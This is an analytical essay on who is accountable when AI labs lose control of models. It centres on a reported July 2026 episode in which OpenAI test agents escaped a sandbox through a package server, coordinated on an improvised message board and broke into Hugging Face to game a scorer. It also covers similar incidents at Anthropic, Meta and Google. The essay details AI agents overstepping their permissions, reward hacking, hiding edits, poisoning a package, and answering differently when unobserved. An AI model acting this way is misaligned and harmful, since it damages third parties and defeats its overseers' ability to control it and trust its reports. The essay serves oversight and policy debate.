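# Who should be accountable when an AI lab loses control of a model

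## The July 2026 incident: how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No person had told them to do so, and OpenAI did not learn what they had done until a week after the attack ended. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a frontier developer, or lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The incident made it a practical question who is accountable when a lab loses control of a model. Accountability means that an actor has to explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. It was far from clear whether any such body existed for a case like this.

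Much of the record comes from OpenAI, the company at fault, which published the fullest account in a technical report on 26 August 2026. Hugging Face's logs also cover the days of the attack, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied how the models behaved. OpenAI is the only source for the events of May and for how its staff responded to them.

### Why labs test models for attack skills

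Dangerous capabilities are abilities of a model that could cause severe harm if a person misused them or if the model acted on its own. Skill at breaking into computers is a leading example. Labs test for these capabilities before they release a model to decide which safeguards (filters, monitors and restrictions) it needs.

The test was ExploitGym. Researchers at UC Berkeley and three other institutions published it in May 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to run it on their own models, according to the software blogger Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. *ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 tasks, all built from real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the core of the Linux operating system. In each task, an agent, which is a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself, receives a known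 flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. As proof, it must bring back a "flag", a piece of data that it is supposed to reach only by breaking in. The best model in the original results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed 157 of the 898 tasks.

Labs run such tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from other systems and the internet. OpenAI's sandboxes were virtual computers in the cloud, with one deliberate opening that let agents install software packages. So that agents could do this without going online, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. The agents could fetch files from Artifactory, which could itself fetch files from the internet. Many of the agents shared one login.

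OpenAI had deliberately switched off most of its other safeguards inside the sandbox because it wanted to know the upper limit of what the model could do. A model with its filters on will refuse to write attack code, so its score measures the filters instead of its ability. OpenAI's aim was reasonable, but with those safeguards off, containing the model depended almost entirely on the sandbox.

### The signs in May and June

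The trouble began with a mistake in a training exercise that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task: a spreadsheet exercise that depended on files stored on Google Drive, when the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying for a long time and attempted to force Artifactory to fetch the files. It failed, but in the process it left a file of its own in Artifactory. Four days later another agent that was missing a file left a note there asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and added to them. By the middle of May the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, although OpenAI had intended them to work in isolation from one another.

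By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory. On 26 May, some of them, by another route, obtained six publicly exposed Hugging Face login tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

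According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology compiled from a conference talk by OpenAI staff, the company began training another experimental model on 11 June. It trained the model for persistence and for collaboration among agents, and had no plan to release it. The model, which did most of what followed, had access to the same Artifactory and so to the messages that agents running earlier models had left there.

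On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The staff who responded traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the run was using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way into the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The activity continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and put it out of service late on 4 July. On 5 July OpenAI declared a security incident. Responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level takeover, took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the message board, blocked the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests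 on 7 July.

The restart was the last real decision people at OpenAI made before the attack. The company says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant. That may well be true, but one team had seen the board in May, and on-call staff had identified it again on 27 June, eight days before the incident those leaders were handling.

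### The break-in

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents got back on the internet through a different weakness in the rebuilt Artifactory. By that afternoon they had a new message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On 9 July an agent looking for ExploitGym solutions found an online application that ran a related test, *CyberGym* (2025), which is built from 1,507 real software flaws. A customer of the cloud company Modal had put the application online without requiring a login. The agent took it over, found nothing helpful, and kept it as a base for later attacks. On 10 July another agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The intrusion itself began on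 11 July, when agents uploaded data files that made Hugging Face's servers expose internal passwords and keys. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from access to one machine to administrator-level control in several of Hugging Face's server clusters. Over the next two days they collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and the company's internal messaging, and copied source code.

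Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 separate actions. Its technical timeline, which the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, dates them to between 9 and 13 July. Most of the actions failed, but the attack worked because agents could try so many paths so quickly and pass on whatever succeeded.

The models write out their reasoning as they work, in what researchers call the chain of thought, and OpenAI has published excerpts. One agent noted that using a leaked login against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped because of the same concern. A third agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although no human had authorised anything. Some agents read the message board, described the activity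 on it as unethical and took no part.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. But later investigations found that most of the agents already had their flags, because they had worked out from the test's public code how to generate them. They held back because they assumed an automatic scorer would also check how they had got the flag. METR concluded that they went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's own version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised any scores.

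### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, when its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Its staff shut the attackers out. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack. The company did not yet know whose model it was, and it had reported the matter to law enforcement. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender handling attack code from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. For some days, Hugging Face had been hindered by safeguards that OpenAI had removed from the attacking models.

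On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own agents were still active inside its research systems. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity around Artifactory's credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. According to the table of events in OpenAI's technical report, agents used the intervening five and a half hours to read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys and take full control of an underlying server.

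OpenAI still had not connected any of this with Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system. OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was the source of the attack.

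OpenAI admitted its models' involvement on 21 July, calling the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". It identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model", which it described a week later as an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. In the 21 July statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it gave no date and did not mention the alarm of 27 June or the outage of 4 July. It disclosed the earlier history in August, first in the conference talk and then in its report.

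### What the agents took, and what they left alone

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained the highest level of control on at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained dozens of keys to outside services that Hugging Face used. Customers were less affected, though the agents accessed the content of five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, and read some operational records of search queries. The agents also moved part of the private material, some of it encrypted, into public repositories on the platform.

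Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets and applications it hosts, and checked that the software it distributes was clean. Agents altered one private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never went into the product. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that every destructive cloud command the agents issued was set only to simulate its effect (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026).

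OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The agents also used leaked logins to enter one account on each of four other services, and in two of those accounts they only read data. A Modal customer temporarily lost control of its application, but Modal's platform was not compromised.

Hugging Face had no part in the test, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials on a large scale and keep staff working around the clock. That was a real burden, though small compared with the damage the agents could have done with the control they held for several days. They stopped short of that for reasons no one at OpenAI had planned.

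### What OpenAI says went wrong

OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score, even if the model did not do the task as intended. Researchers have long known about this problem, which they call reward hacking. In one case that OpenAI found afterwards, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not read. It found a flaw in the set-up, obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that fed into the main model of the July attack, and found that this kind of probing had become more frequent as training went on. In rare cases, agents in that run had also learned to pass messages through channels they were not supposed to use, and training had reinforced that as well.

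Impossible tasks made matters worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's makers had suspected that some could not be solved. Those 198 tasks are 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also given some agents far more room to reason than its customers get, to find the agents' limits. Agents did not reliably give up, and the longer one worked on a task, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox.

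In its technical report, OpenAI calls this "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", citing impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. The combination may have been hard to foresee, but none of the three factors was a surprise on its own. ExploitGym's makers had raised the possibility of unsolvable tasks, OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and OpenAI staff had twice seen the message board.

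OpenAI already had automated monitors that checked a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The argument for switching off filters does not apply to monitors, since a monitor that only raises an alarm does not lower a model's score. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team to the first relevant activity more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

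That estimate is plausible, but it applies to a system that OpenAI expanded and improved after the event, with this behaviour in mind. It also assumes that the people who received the alert would have acted on it. On 27 June, a different tool raised an alarm, and the people who investigated let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

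OpenAI published two slightly different judgements of how it had handled the early signs, both on the same day. Its technical report said that some of the signs "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter public account used "should". The difference matters for accountability because "should" comes close to admitting a fault, whereas "could" describes a missed chance. OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had dealt with the warnings when it published both accounts. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the agents had any clear order to stay within bounds.

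After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported incidents in which agents had escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Further cases came to light at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the following months.

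## What counts as losing control of a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, reserves the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly ...". This is one of the two definitions with the broadest expert backing. The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI admitted its models played a part, does not meet it, because OpenAI regained control by stopping its test runs. Three days after that admission, however, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported in TIME that observers saw the attack as the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

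The dispute over what counts as loss of control matters in practice because a lab's duty to prevent or report it applies only to events that meet the definition.

### How the definitions differ

The Safety Report deliberately sets a strict standard for loss of control. Such a scenario requires models that can undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The report explicitly excludes cases where present-day models do things their developers or users did not intend. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses. That phrase left it unclear whether a case would count if recovery were possible but ruinous, and the new wording includes such cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency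 response, adopts the new wording because it limits the term to catastrophic cases.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which guides developers in complying with the EU AI Act, defines loss of control far more broadly, as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing group Apollo Research, found that this conflicts with the Safety Report's wording of that year. They said that under the Code, a model that cheats on a test is arguably already out of control, since its user cannot reliably direct it to do the task. They also cited a coding agent that wiped an entire live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The Safety Report's definition would not cover everyday failures like these.

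Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, say developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They build on Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between systems that follow orders literally, systems that interpret them with common sense, and systems that work out what the person probably wants. They count a failure at either of the last two as loss of control. A system can therefore obey an order exactly and still be out of control if its developer didn't want the result.

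| Definition | Must there be harm? | Must the model be unstoppable? | Must it act against instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not in the wording, though the scenarios are severe | Yes, or stoppable only at extreme cost | Not in the wording; it must be outside anyone's control |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | No | No, unreliable direction is enough | Usually, if direction is what fails |
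| Uuk and colleagues | No | No | No, acting against the developer's intention is enough |

Stix and colleagues collected other definitions that widen the range. Researchers at the policy institute RAND include "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences" in theirs, so a harmless escape might not qualify. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader and lists any behaviour contrary to a designer's or operator's instructions. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", which seems fair.

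The Safety Report's definition is useful for planning for disaster but not for accountability, because by the time an event met it, it would be too late to ask the company for an explanation. The Code's wording is too broad. If a model is out of control whenever it ignores an instruction, labs lose control many times a day. A workable definition between the two is that an operator loses control when a model acts outside the operator's direction and the operator either fails to notice or cannot promptly stop it. The operator is whoever is running the model, which in an internal test is the developer. An event can qualify without causing harm, though harm affects how serious it is.

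*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) supports the part about noticing. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and control can fail at any of these steps. If a company has a working off switch but nobody is watching the alarms, control fails at the sensing step.

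"Promptly" remains a matter of judgement. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for its most severe alerts is one possible yardstick.

Stix and colleagues offer a scale for severity. They call an event a deviation if it does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, bounded loss of control if it does great damage and is hard to contain, and strict loss of control if it is permanent and total, as in human extinction. They cap a deviation at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. The July attack was a deviation on any plausible estimate of its damage.

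### Neighbouring kinds of failure

A containment failure occurs when a model reaches systems or networks that its operator meant to keep it out of. This can happen without loss of control, as when staff see an agent get through a gap in its sandbox and stop it within a minute. A user can also lose control of an agent without a containment failure, for example if the agent deletes a database it had full permission to edit and the user finds out only afterwards. Both failures happened together at OpenAI in July.

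When a person directs a model to do harm, the model is still under someone's control, even if it is the wrong person's. Prompt injection is a less clear case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes attacks in which someone hides instructions in a website or database that an agent reads, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. The operator has lost control to another person, who can share the blame. No one outside OpenAI took control this way in July.

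Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, is likewise in charge of it, since they can run it without the developer's safeguards. The case would be different if a model copied out its own weights and ran somewhere its developer couldn't shut it down.

Ordinary software faults are harder to separate from loss of control. The Safety Report treats invented facts, bad arithmetic and even an agent that sent a user's private image to an outside tool as reliability problems. The July agents differed from a conventional program that crashes because they were pursuing a result, and tried one route after another to reach it. But Stix and colleagues accept that a malfunction with no conflicting goal behind it could also cause loss of control. The working definition does not depend on why the model strayed, which helps when people cannot agree on the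 reason.

### Hard cases

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview had emailed one of its researchers. According to the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, a simulated user had told the model to try to break out of a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher. The model got onto the wider internet from a system that Anthropic had meant to limit to a few services, and sent the message. Booth describes this as a model gaining unauthorised access, which makes it sound like an escape, but the model had been following instructions up to that point. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

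So the email, the best-known part of the episode, was not a loss of control. The postings may have been, because they fell outside the model's instructions, but that depends on how soon Anthropic's staff noticed them. The episode falls far short of the Safety Report's definition. Anthropic notes that the model did not fully escape, since it showed no ability to reach its own weights or any internal system.

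Some less famous incidents in the same system card look worse. One early version of Mythos edited files it had no permission to edit and kept the changes out of the project's history. When a researcher asked another early version to end a single evaluation, it also shut down every user's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of Mythos and admits it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed the early versions internally.

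A model might also leave its sandbox without affecting anyone. In *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*, Saunders describes a similar case, which OpenAI disclosed unprompted on 20 July. A model found a flaw in its sandbox in about an hour and used it to propose a change to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This was a containment failure. Whether it was also a loss of control depends on what the model had been asked to do and how quickly OpenAI noticed and stopped it. The lack of a victim does not change that, but it makes outsiders unlikely to raise the alarm.

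A model that does harm while following instructions is harder to classify. If the operator wanted the harm, this is misuse. If the operator gave a careless order and the model followed it literally, Uuk and colleagues would count this as a failure of control. The working definition gives the same result if "direction" includes what the operator obviously meant, as it should. For example, an order to solve a hacking exercise does not cover hacking a stranger. Otherwise, a lab could defend almost anything by saying that the model had followed its orders literally. The July agents did have orders to attack software, so the unpublished wording of those orders matters.

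In some cases, as in July, the operator could have stopped the model but was not watching it. Treating a working off switch as proof of control would reward ignorance, because the less a lab monitors, the longer it can say it was in control. The EU Code leaves a little room for a lab to argue that it never lost control, since it could still have shut the model down, but a lab whose agents are breaking into another company can hardly say that it was reliably directing them.

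Definitions differ on whose control matters. In a later case, which Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub during a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic had trained the model, but the institute was running it. Chin and colleagues observe that, in the same situation, one group may be in control while another has lost it. Any loss of control here was the institute's under the working definition, but Anthropic's under the definition that Uuk and colleagues use.

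### Bad security or a rogue model

People who agree that OpenAI lost control still disagree about why. Klonick (2026), a law professor, gives a mundane explanation in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare. She argues that OpenAI switched off its own safeguards, misconfigured its sandbox and exposed another company to harm. The models, she writes, "escaped because someone left the door open". She reads OpenAI's first statement as both an apology and an advertisement, because it attributed the failure to how capable and determined the models were. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

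Thallam argued in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Lawfare, November 2026) that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. He does not claim to know whether the labs' talk of dangerous models is hype, and thinks the same things need fixing either way. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that one connected to a package service was never truly sealed. She used to audit safety at nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

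Klonick wrote a month before OpenAI's technical report, and its account of the leaky sandbox and the missed warnings helps her case.

The same investigations also found behaviour that a badly built sandbox does not explain. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the agents' interest in the test's scorer was like that of students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so that they can swap it. She said that securing test environments is a "losing battle" on its own, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Booth that if OpenAI could not contain these models, everyone should worry about far more powerful ones. An OpenAI employee told Booth that it is "impossible to patch every single thing that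 a creative AI can do".

The Mythos 5 test is even harder to square with the security reading. Anthropic says the test ran with internet access on, so the model attacked a real project without having to get past any barrier. Thallam's side could reply that the fault was running such a test on the open internet. That is reasonable, but they would be conceding that the model would do harm if given the chance.

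Laboratory research is inconclusive. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of traits such as deception, self-preservation and reward hacking, and judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that it exists but has serious limitations. None of the studies scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and all of them concerned models from mid-2025 or earlier. The July attack is better evidence in one respect, because the agents were acting on real systems, but it was a single chain of events at one company.

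Blame is simpler to assign under the security reading, in which OpenAI is an ordinary firm that cut corners. Klonick wants ordinary remedies: mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, and liability for harm to third parties. She fears that the other reading will push Congress towards kill switches, which would do nothing about a carelessly built test.

On the rogue-model reading, OpenAI may be less to blame or more, depending on whether anyone could have foreseen what the models would do. If nobody could have, OpenAI was unlucky. But Fortune (2026) published the argument that people had long expected such an event, and that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent it. A company that knows this and runs the model anyway has made a choice, and the people who made it are much more senior than the engineers who configured the sandbox.

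On the evidence from July, both readings are true. A properly sealed sandbox would have prevented the attack whatever the agents were after. The attack would also have been prevented if all the agents had stopped when they recognised a login as unauthorised, as a few did. OpenAI built the sandbox and trained the models, so blaming one rather than the other does not reduce its responsibility. The dispute matters more for what should happen next. If bad security was the whole problem, competent engineers can fix it this year. If the models' behaviour was part of the problem, better sandboxes give labs time to correct that behaviour, and a lab that relies on sandboxes alone will have less excuse next time.

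### Who decides when the developer denies it

OpenAI admitted what its models had done. Another lab might not, and outsiders would have trouble proving it wrong. A victim's logs can show that an agent broke in and perhaps where it came from, but not what instructions it had or who at the lab saw the alarms. Those facts distinguish a loss of control from a deliberate act or an ordinary breach. A lab could even have reason to falsely claim a loss of control, since blaming a model is more comfortable than blaming an employee. Saunders notes that OpenAI did not answer when the news site TechCrunch asked whether a person or a model had configured the test environment.

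Doubts can remain even when investigators have access to the records. The outside researchers who examined the July attack had six days on OpenAI's premises to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. According to Axios, they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. They do not believe that agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm this. They also looked mainly at the week of 7 to 13 July, although the first signs dated from May.

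For now, the developer is the first and often the only one to judge whether an incident counts as losing control. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) takes the July attack as evidence that the US needs stronger rules on sharing information about such incidents. Arnold, who works at the legal think tank LawAI, has since said voluntary company reports are not enough and called for mandatory reporting backed by the ability to investigate.

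An investigator with that power could at least apply the working definition using records of the agent's instructions and permissions, when the first alert came, and when the agent stopped. The developer holds nearly all of these records. If it denies having lost control but will not produce them, its denial deserves little weight.

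## Who could be held responsible, and on what grounds

People can agree that a model was out of control and still disagree about who should answer for it. Between 30 July and 18 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each admitted that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests run by the same security-testing contractor, Irregular. A British government body was in charge of another test in July. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, that companies mostly "bear no responsibility" for such attacks and that "no clear responsible party can be identified". They base this on the main US hacking law, which requires intent, but someone can also be held responsible on other grounds.

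### What accountability requires

In a widely used 2007 account, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. Once the forum has asked its questions and reached a judgement, the actor may face consequences.

US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking for a time-stamped account of Meta's incident, the model's full instructions and the name of any federal agency Meta had told, by 7 September. Her request had an actor (Meta), a forum (the senator) and detailed questions, but it lacked other parts of accountability. A single senator cannot compel a company to reply or penalise it for refusing, so Meta had no obligation to explain and faced no formal consequences.

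People often confuse accountability with moral responsibility, blame and liability, but it differs from all three. Someone is morally responsible for an outcome if it can fairly be put down to their choices. Blame adds the judgement that they chose badly. Liability is a legal duty, imposed by a court or regulator, to pay, stop an activity or accept punishment. An airline has to explain a crash to investigators even if its crew did everything right, so it is accountable without being to blame. Under strict liability, a court can make a company pay without finding any fault.

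### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody was to blame. He started from the common view in ethics that it is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew enough to foresee it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets both conditions because its engineers wrote the rules the machine follows. A learning machine develops its behaviour from data and experience. Its maker did not write the resulting rules and often cannot read them, so the maker cannot predict or control what the machine will do in a new situation, and neither can the user. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control to deserve the blame, and he called this the responsibility gap. He thought society must either accept the gap or give up such machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

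Some events in 2026 support him. In September, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not shown that its models could misbehave this badly. It then searched its training for a single root cause and did not find one.

People can be to blame for harm they could not prevent when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid the crash, but he could have decided not to drive. Labs also make many choices before they lose control of a model. OpenAI, for example, chose to train its model for persistence, switch off most of its safeguards and restart its tests after the July outage.

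Foresight does not have to extend to the details either. Nobody could have predicted the exact route that OpenAI's agents took into Hugging Face, but anyone who tells a model skilled at hacking to break into a target, from a machine that might be online, can foresee that it may break into the wrong one. What a lab could have found out matters too. Anthropic began to review its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, and found signs of trouble the same day. Searching is easier for someone who knows what to look for, but the earliest cases dated from April, months before the review.

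Even if a lab could not have foreseen the harm, someone may still have to answer for it, because the duty to explain does not depend on fault. California already bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Matthias's argument is strongest when a careful lab runs a well-sealed test and the model misbehaves in a way no one has seen before, but none of the 2026 cases comes close to meeting those conditions.

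Responsibility is harder to assign inside companies, where so many people contribute to a decision that each of them seems to have done or known too little to deserve blame for the result. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. OpenAI's missed warnings are an example. The staff who saw the agents' message board in May and June and the leaders who handled the July response each have a partial excuse, yet OpenAI as a whole had the information it needed.

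Bovens describes four ways to deal with this. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, hold its leaders answerable for everyone below them, hold every member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. Treating the company as one actor is the most practical for outsiders, who cannot see who did what. But shareholders then bear the cost of a risk that a particular executive approved. Blunt Rochester's letter suggests a remedy. She also asked who at Meta has the authority to approve running a model with fewer refusals, and if a lab has to name that person before a test begins, it will be harder to lose track of the decision afterwards.

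### Comparing the candidates

Four questions help determine who could be held responsible: who had control, who knew or could have known about the danger, who stood to benefit, and who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The last comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that this party should often bear the cost of an accident.

| Candidate | Control | Knowledge | Benefit | Cheap prevention |
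|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | Trains the model, sets its safeguards and commissions tests | Holds test records and earlier warnings | Sells the finished model | Check the network, watch the logs, state the limits in the prompt |
| Its officers and board | Approve risks, budgets and restarts | Often only what staff report to them | Pay and shares | Require a named person to approve risky tests |
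| A testing contractor | Builds the test environment | Knows the set-up, but less about the model | Fees and reputation | Check the connection and the names of targets |
| A business deploying the model | Chooses tasks and permissions | Knows its own systems, but little about training | Cheaper or faster work | Limit what the model can reach |
| A victim with weak security | Only its own systems | Knows nothing of the test | None | Fix its own weaknesses |
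| The model | Chooses each step | Sometimes recognises a real target | None that anyone has shown | Stop, if its training has taught it to |

The case for holding the lab responsible is the strongest on all four grounds. Its best defence is that tests exist to find dangerous behaviour before it reaches the public, so punishing labs for what their tests find could lead them to test less or hide the results. That is a good reason to be lenient with a lab that finds a dangerous ability inside a sealed environment. The defence is much weaker when the lab's model has broken into a stranger's database, because the stranger never agreed to take part in the test.

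No business had deployed the model in these tests, but one could easily be involved in the next case. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) that its more widely available sibling, Fable 5, has. A customer that accepts those terms and gives the model broad permissions takes on far more responsibility than someone using an ordinary chatbot.

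Weak security is a poor reason to hold a victim responsible. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor Irregular wrote that the real domain its tests had hit "lacked several common security practices" and was therefore easy for most leading models to exploit. Irregular was arguing that the break-in showed nothing special about any one model. A court dividing up the costs may also consider the weak security, but the domain's owner had no part in the test and nothing to gain from it.

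The model itself cannot be held accountable because it can neither reliably explain its conduct nor bear consequences. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its conduct, the model gave inconsistent answers and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its reply. It has no money to pay compensation. Its developer can retrain it, but that is a repair by a company whose own conduct is in question.

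### One contractor, four labs

Irregular is a Tel Aviv company that builds simulated computer networks and tests how well AI models can attack them. It raised $80 million in 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery. The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises. The model had to fetch a flag, as in ExploitGym, but from a fictional company's systems. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but the machines they used were online.

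A second mistake made the open connection more dangerous. Irregular had given one fictional company a name that matched a real domain. It normally checks for such matches, and it attributes missing this little-known domain to "human oversight". The models also had the simulated target's internal addresses. In most runs they stayed inside the simulation, but in a few they attacked the real domain.

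It is less clear who was at fault for the connection. Irregular ran the environment and says the access was unintentional. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's spokesperson calling it "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic was more willing to share the blame. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew the machines were online. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source with a similar account, who said that Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically ran with internet access. If so, people on each side may have assumed that the other side had settled them.

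Anthropic has given the most detail about the victims, though it has not named them. Its July report covered three organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company whose domain matched the fictional name. In four separate runs it took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's September reassessment adds that it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
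- Mythos 5 reached a security company by accident. It had uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. In about an hour 15 real systems installed it, including the security company's malware scanner, which leaked credentials that Mythos 5 then used to get further in.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's online application using well-known techniques. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

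Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

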